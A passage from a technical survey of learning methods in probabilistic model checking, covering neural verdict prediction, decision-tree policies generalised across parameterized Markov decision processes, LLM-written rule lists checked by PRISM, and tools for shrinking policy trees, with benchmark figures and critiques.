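| Cycle with rare progress | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
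| Sparse model, 100 states | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.7 | 0.958 |

The certificate was valid in all seven cases, although the theory guaranteed this in only four. A user could not rely on its validity in the other three, because computing the actual decrease requires the true probabilities.

Answering the yes-or-no question is also much easier than learning the certificate. Akshay and colleagues show that a finite system under a fixed policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state exactly when every state has some path to it, so the answer depends only on which transitions are possible. With 100 states and p_min = 0.1, each state has at most ten possible next states, and 94 samples per state are enough to observe every possible transition with probability at least 95%. A graph search then gives the answer. The numerical certificate is worth the additional samples only if the user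 also wants a bound on the expected time to the target.

### A network that gives the verdict itself

*A GNN Based Approach to LTL Model Checking* (Mukherjee and Rompf, 2021) uses a neural network to decide whether a system without probabilities meets a requirement, with no separate check of the result. A graph represents the system's possible infinite runs, and a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses the requirement, such as every request eventually getting an answer. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph, takes both as input and outputs yes or no.

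The paper reports that the network is up to 17 times faster than existing tools. The network took about 7 minutes for 10,000 pairs of system and formula, while the tool LTL3BA took about 2 hours for a single pair with a very long formula. The factor of 17 seems to be 120 minutes divided by 7, which compares LTL3BA's time for one pair with the network's time for 10,000. Per pair, the network was about 170,000 times as fast on the longest formulas. On formulas shorter than 50 symbols, it was barely faster, taking 42 milliseconds to LTL3BA's 50 or so.

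The network's accuracy depended on how varied the formulas were in the pairs labelled "no". When those pairs all shared one formula, the network was right on 98% of the test pairs. With 5,000 different formulas, it was right on 92% of the training pairs but only 57% of the test pairs. Guessing would be right on 50%, because half of all pairs were labelled "yes". Some of the "no" labels may also be wrong. Mukherjee and Rompf made these pairs by matching each system with a formula that produces a different graph, but a system can still satisfy such a formula. For instance, a system in which a condition always holds also satisfies a formula that requires the condition to hold eventually.

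Even at 98% accuracy, a network that predicts verdicts gets about 20 of every 1,000 wrong, and the user cannot tell which ones. A network that proposed certificates and was wrong 43% of the time could still be useful, because the check would reject its failures and the program could try again. The verdict network also does not avoid state-space explosion, since it needs a full list of the system's states and transitions as input.

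## Decision trees that carry a policy from small models to huge ones

A learning method that needs a full list of a model's states can't be used when the model is too large to list. In *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) learn from small versions of the model instead. They point out that huge benchmark models are usually huge because someone set a parameter, such as the number of stations in a network, to a large value. Their program solves a few versions with small parameters exactly and learns a policy that also applies to the large version.

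The policy is a decision tree. Each inner node checks a condition on one state variable, such as whether x is above 3, and the result determines which branch to follow. Each leaf contains the action to take. Because the conditions refer to variables and not to individual states, the tree also gives an action for every state of a larger version of the model.

The method has three steps:

1. The user chooses one or more small versions of the model.
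2. Storm computes an optimal policy for each. For every state that this policy can reach, except the targets, the program records the values of the state variables and the chosen action.
3. A standard algorithm learns one tree from all the records.

At each node, the algorithm picks the test that best separates the actions, and it keeps splitting until no test can separate the remaining records. Azeem and colleagues let the tree fit the records as closely as possible because optimal policies contain no noise. Most users of decision trees stop splitting earlier to avoid fitting noise. If the policies for the small versions choose different actions in the same state, the leaf uses the most frequent one. Training on one or two small versions was often enough.

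### One tree for any number of blocks

The paper's example is a row of k blocks. A state (m, x) gives the block number m and the position x inside that block. The system starts in (0, 0), from which action a leads to block 1. At position 0 of a block, a moves to position 1 and b stays put. At position 1, a returns to position 0 and b leaves the block. Leaving the last block leads straight to the target, while leaving any earlier block leads to the next block or to a sink, each with probability 0.5.

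The best policy picks a at position 0 and b at position 1. The system then has to survive k − 1 risky exits, so the value is 0.5^(k−1). This is 1 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2 and about 0.001 for k = 11.

For k = 1, the optimal policy gives three records.

| Block m | Position x | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a |
| 1 | 0 | a |
| 1 | 1 | b |

The algorithm compares tests by their Gini impurity, the probability that two random draws from the same group have different actions. Testing whether m is above 0 puts an a and a b in the same group, which has an impurity of 0.5. The average impurity across the groups, weighted by size, is 1/3. Testing whether x is above 0 separates the actions completely, so the impurity is 0. The finished tree therefore needs only this test, and it picks b if x is above 0 and a otherwise.

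This tree comes from a model with five states, but it is optimal for every k. For k = 10¹⁵, a list of values would take up 16 petabytes at eight bytes per number, while the tree still has three nodes. The method relies on the best action staying the same as k changes. Learning the values instead of the actions would not have worked, because the value of state (1, 0) falls from 1 when k = 1 to about 0.001 when k = 11.

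### Matching actions by label

Model checkers number the actions, and these numbers can change with the parameter. Azeem and colleagues illustrate this with the dining philosophers, who sit around a table and share forks. With three philosophers, actions 0 to 2 make the first, second or third philosopher think, and actions 3 to 5 make one of them eat. With four philosophers, action 3 makes the fourth one think, so a tree that had learned to pick action 3 to make the first philosopher eat would make the fourth one think instead.

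The program therefore labels every action with its philosopher and its line in the model description, and the tree's leaves use these labels. Each label has to be unique. In PRISM's language, components whose actions share a label must perform them at the same time, so a repeated label would change the model.

A new component also brings new variables and new actions, and a tree learned without that component uses neither. If a leaf's action is unavailable in the current state, the program picks an available one at random, but this never happened in the experiments.

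### What the tree's value proves

In the large model, the tree defines one fixed policy, so its value is a lower bound on the maximum probability or an upper bound on the minimum. A model checker can compute this value from the Markov chain that the policy induces.

If the chain is too large, the program has to simulate it, and the bound then holds only with a stated confidence. Four of the reported experiments required simulation. For the network protocol CSMA with eight stations, the sampled estimate of the tree's value was 0.03, although no policy can go below the true minimum of 0.04. The estimate had an error margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, so it supports only the claim that the minimum is at most 0.08.

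Learning a tree took less than five seconds for most models and about three minutes for Zeroconf, regardless of the size of the version the tree was later applied to. Evaluating the tree can take far longer. The simulation took 5.7 hours for eight stations, and the evaluation ran out of time or memory for 13. An engineer can still use a tree that couldn't be evaluated, but won't know how good it is.

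Even the exact value of the tree's policy does not show how far it is from the optimum. Azeem and colleagues expect the tree to stay close to the optimum on larger models if it matches the optimum at every size Storm can solve and its value changes smoothly beyond those sizes. This extrapolation is reasonable evidence that the tree remains near-optimal, but it does not guarantee it.

### Results on 21 cases

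The evaluation covered 21 cases, each combining a model, a question and a parameter to increase. Storm had one hour and 8 gigabytes of memory to find the optimum. Azeem and colleagues also compared the trees with smart policy sampling, 1,000 random fixed policies, and choosing an action uniformly at random at every step.

They count the trees as near-optimal in 13 cases. The trees beat smart sampling in two of the other eight, apparently both questions about a consensus protocol with a growing number of processes. The table shows a selection, with the near-optimal cases first. A dash means the method gave no result.

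| Question | Version | Optimum | Tree | Smart sampling | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewire, minimum | deadline 500 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| CSMA, some station succeeds, minimum | 5 stations | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Zeroconf, maximum | N = 32,000 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Philosophers, maximum | 34 philosophers | – | 1 | 0.49 | 1 |
| mer, maximum | 55,000 requests | – | 0.20 | – | – |
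| mer, maximum | x = 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Consensus, disagreement, maximum | 7 processes | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CSMA, all stations succeed, maximum | 5 stations | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Pac-Man is caught, minimum | 25 steps | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

The most impressive result is for mer with 55,000 requests. The model describes a program that shares resources on a Mars rover, and the property checked is the probability that it grants two conflicting requests at once. The tree, built from a version with a single request, matched the optimum of 0.20 at 1,000 and 21,000 requests and gave the same value at 55,000, where Storm failed. Smart sampling gave no result because its simulated runs got stuck in end components.

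In at least seven of the 13 cases, choosing actions uniformly at random gave the same value to within the sampling error of 0.01, so the total makes the method look stronger than it is. With 34 philosophers, for example, both the tree and the uniform choice reached the target with probability 1. The tree made a clear difference on Firewire, CSMA with more stations, mer with more requests, and one version of Zeroconf.

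Another result's status as near-optimal depends on the measure of error. For Zeroconf with a deadline of 200, the minimum probability is 5.02 × 10⁻²⁰⁷ and the tree achieves 2.62 × 10⁻⁴³. The difference has no practical importance because both probabilities are negligible. But the tree's value is about 10¹⁶³ times the optimum, so by relative error this would be the worst result in the evaluation.

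### Why some trees failed

In Pac-Man, the parameter is the number of steps for which the player must avoid the ghosts. The tree came from a five-step game, where it is optimal. Over 200 steps, a player following the tree is almost certain to be caught, while the best policy keeps that probability at 0.55. A policy that only has to survive five steps can move the player into a corner where the ghosts catch it on the sixth.

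Adding components causes trouble when the answer depends on all of them. To maximise the probability that every CSMA station gets its message through, a policy must take every station into account, but a tree learned from models with two and three stations has no tests for the fourth and fifth. The problem does not arise when the goal is to minimise the probability that some station succeeds, because, according to Azeem and colleagues, a policy that deals only with the first three stations is enough.

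On the mer model, the optimum rose from 0.20 to 0.67 as x, the probability that a user keeps a resource, increased, but the tree's value stayed at 0.20. Azeem and colleagues explain that the best action depends on x, which the tree cannot test because x is a transition probability, not a state variable.

A later experiment casts some doubt on this explanation. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented the method and learned a tree from three small versions of mer instead of one. This tree came within 5% of the optimum on every test version, including those with new values of x, and the paper reports that the optimal actions hardly change. The original tree may have failed because it was learned from a single version with one request and x = 0.01.

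Azeem and colleagues name two instances in which random policies did better than the tree. One is CSMA with three stations, where the probability that all stations succeed averaged 0.68 under the random policies and was 0.52 under the tree. The random policies also did better with five stations (0.24 to 0.05) and six (0.11 to 0.01). In the other instance, Pac-Man with 25 steps, the average random policy did slightly worse than the tree, but the best of the 1,000 was caught in 69% of its simulated games, compared with 87% for the tree. The lowest of 1,000 estimates is probably too low, but with 1,000 games per policy this explains only about 5 of the 18 percentage points between them.

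### Features instead of coordinates

Arya and colleagues also tested the method on grids where a robot must visit three goals in order and avoid a moving obstacle. They learned trees on small grids and checked them on new grids against fixed requirements, such as reaching each goal with probability at least 0.8. The trees almost always failed. A tree that tests the robot's row and column encodes where to turn on the training maps, which is useless when the goals are somewhere else.

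Trees did much better when they could test features that a person had written for the task, such as whether a move brings the robot closer to the next goal. Arya and colleagues also had language models write ordered lists of rules over these features. PRISM checked each list on the training grids, and the language model revised the list after receiving a report of where and why it failed. The table shows the share of test instances on which each kind of policy met all the requirements. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the rule lists in the table.

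| Test | Tree over state variables | Tree over features | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grids | 1% | 58% | 91% |
| Grids with a common layout | 0% | 60% | 89% |
| Pac-Man, 50 and 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| mer, new values of x | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| mer, more requests | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The features helped on the grids but made the trees worse on mer. No method solved the long Pac-Man games, but the requirement was strict. At 50 steps, the probability of being caught could exceed the optimum by at most 0.009.

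The program has PRISM check a stored rule list on each new instance before using it, so a list that does not work there causes a delay rather than an unsafe run. The median check took 2.7 seconds. On the grids, computing a new policy took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list. Writing a new list took a median of 13 minutes, which is worthwhile only if the list works on several instances. For Pac-Man with 100 steps, PRISM could not build the full model, but it could check the rule lists because they left only 14.1 million states.

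### Repairing a tree with counterexamples

*Counterexample-Guided Policy Improvement for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the large model to correct a tree learned from small ones. The program simulates the tree's policy on the large model and looks for runs that reach a bad state or loop. It then tries other actions at the point of failure, adds the better ones to the training data and updates the tree, repeating this until it finds no more failures. The paper describes ongoing work and has no experiments.

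The proposal covers only goals that the policy must reach with probability 1. For such a goal, a single run that reaches a dead end proves that the policy is wrong. If the best possible probability is 0.9, even an optimal policy fails in a tenth of its runs, so a failed run does not show that the policy needs repair. Deciding whether the policy fails too often would require knowing the optimal probability, which is hard to compute for a large model.

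Simulation is weaker evidence than the proposal suggests, even for goals with probability 1. A run that has gone round a loop a thousand times may still leave it later, so a loop is a counterexample only if the model's graph has no way out of it. A search that finds no more failures may have missed a rare one. Testing one large instance also does not prove anything about the others, although Azeem and colleagues write that the refinement ensures the property on all instances.

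### Trading value for a smaller tree

Researchers used decision trees to describe policies long before they used them to carry policies to larger models. A model checker normally outputs a policy as a table with one row per state, and nobody can read a table with a million rows. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that turns such a table into a tree and lets an expert suggest useful tests. But a tree that reproduces every decision can also be enormous. For a mutual exclusion protocol with five processes, the tool produced a tree with 171,373 nodes.

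*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user give up a limited amount of value for a smaller tree. The tool first uses Storm to solve the whole model. It then drops every state where the choice of action hardly matters, for instance because the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the target from there differ by less than ε. It learns a tree from the remaining states, cuts off branches that have little effect, and uses Storm to compute the tree's value. If the loss exceeds ε, the tool cuts less and tries again.

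The tool also accepts several optimal actions per state, which makes it easier to find one action that suits many states. But if the robot with two routes can wait at Start, waiting has the same value as the detour, even though a policy that always waits never reaches Site. The tool therefore accepts an action only if it has the best value and some chance of bringing the system closer to the target.

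In a small grid world where a robot sometimes slides downhill, the exact tree has 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant decisions reduces it to 21 without any loss, and allowing a loss of 0.001 reduces it to five. Under the five-node tree, the robot goes up to the edge, then right, then down.

Kinská and colleagues tested 38 benchmarks, most of them with 40,000 to 500,000 states. With ε = 0.01, the smallest trees had at most 15 nodes on 30 benchmarks and a single node on 18. A single-node tree always picks the same action, or a random one when that action is unavailable. For the mutual exclusion protocol, the tree shrinks from 171,373 nodes to one because the best probability is 1 in every reachable state. This protocol is also among the 13 cases where 1–2–3–Go! was near-optimal, and choosing actions uniformly at random achieves 1 there as well. Many standard benchmarks evidently require few real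 decisions, which makes them a weak test of any method for finding policies.

Other tools search for small trees directly. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) presents dtPaynt, which looks for the best tree of a given depth. It computes the best policy of any kind and uses a solver to check whether a tree of that depth can express it. If not, the tool splits the possible trees into groups and repeats the procedure for each, skipping any group whose best policy is no better than a tree it has already found. In a small maze, the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and requires a tree of depth 4, while the best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. On a CSMA model with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt reduced an existing tree from 236 inner nodes to 22 and lost less than 1% of the value.

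dtPaynt solved only 15 of the 38 benchmarks of Kinská and colleagues within 20 minutes. The strongest competitor was dtNESt, a tool from Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues (2025), in *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs*, which learns a tree and then repeatedly looks for smaller replacements for parts of it. The trees from dtControl 2+ε were at most half as large on 23 benchmarks. However, Kinská and colleagues ran their own tool in 12 configurations and kept the smallest tree, which gave it an advantage.

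Unlike 1–2–3–Go!, dtControl 2+ε guarantees that its tree is within ε of the optimum, but this requires Storm to solve the whole model first. Kinská and colleagues mention that a user can apply the finished tree to other versions of the model. The guarantee does not cover those versions, so the user would have to evaluate the tree again on each one.
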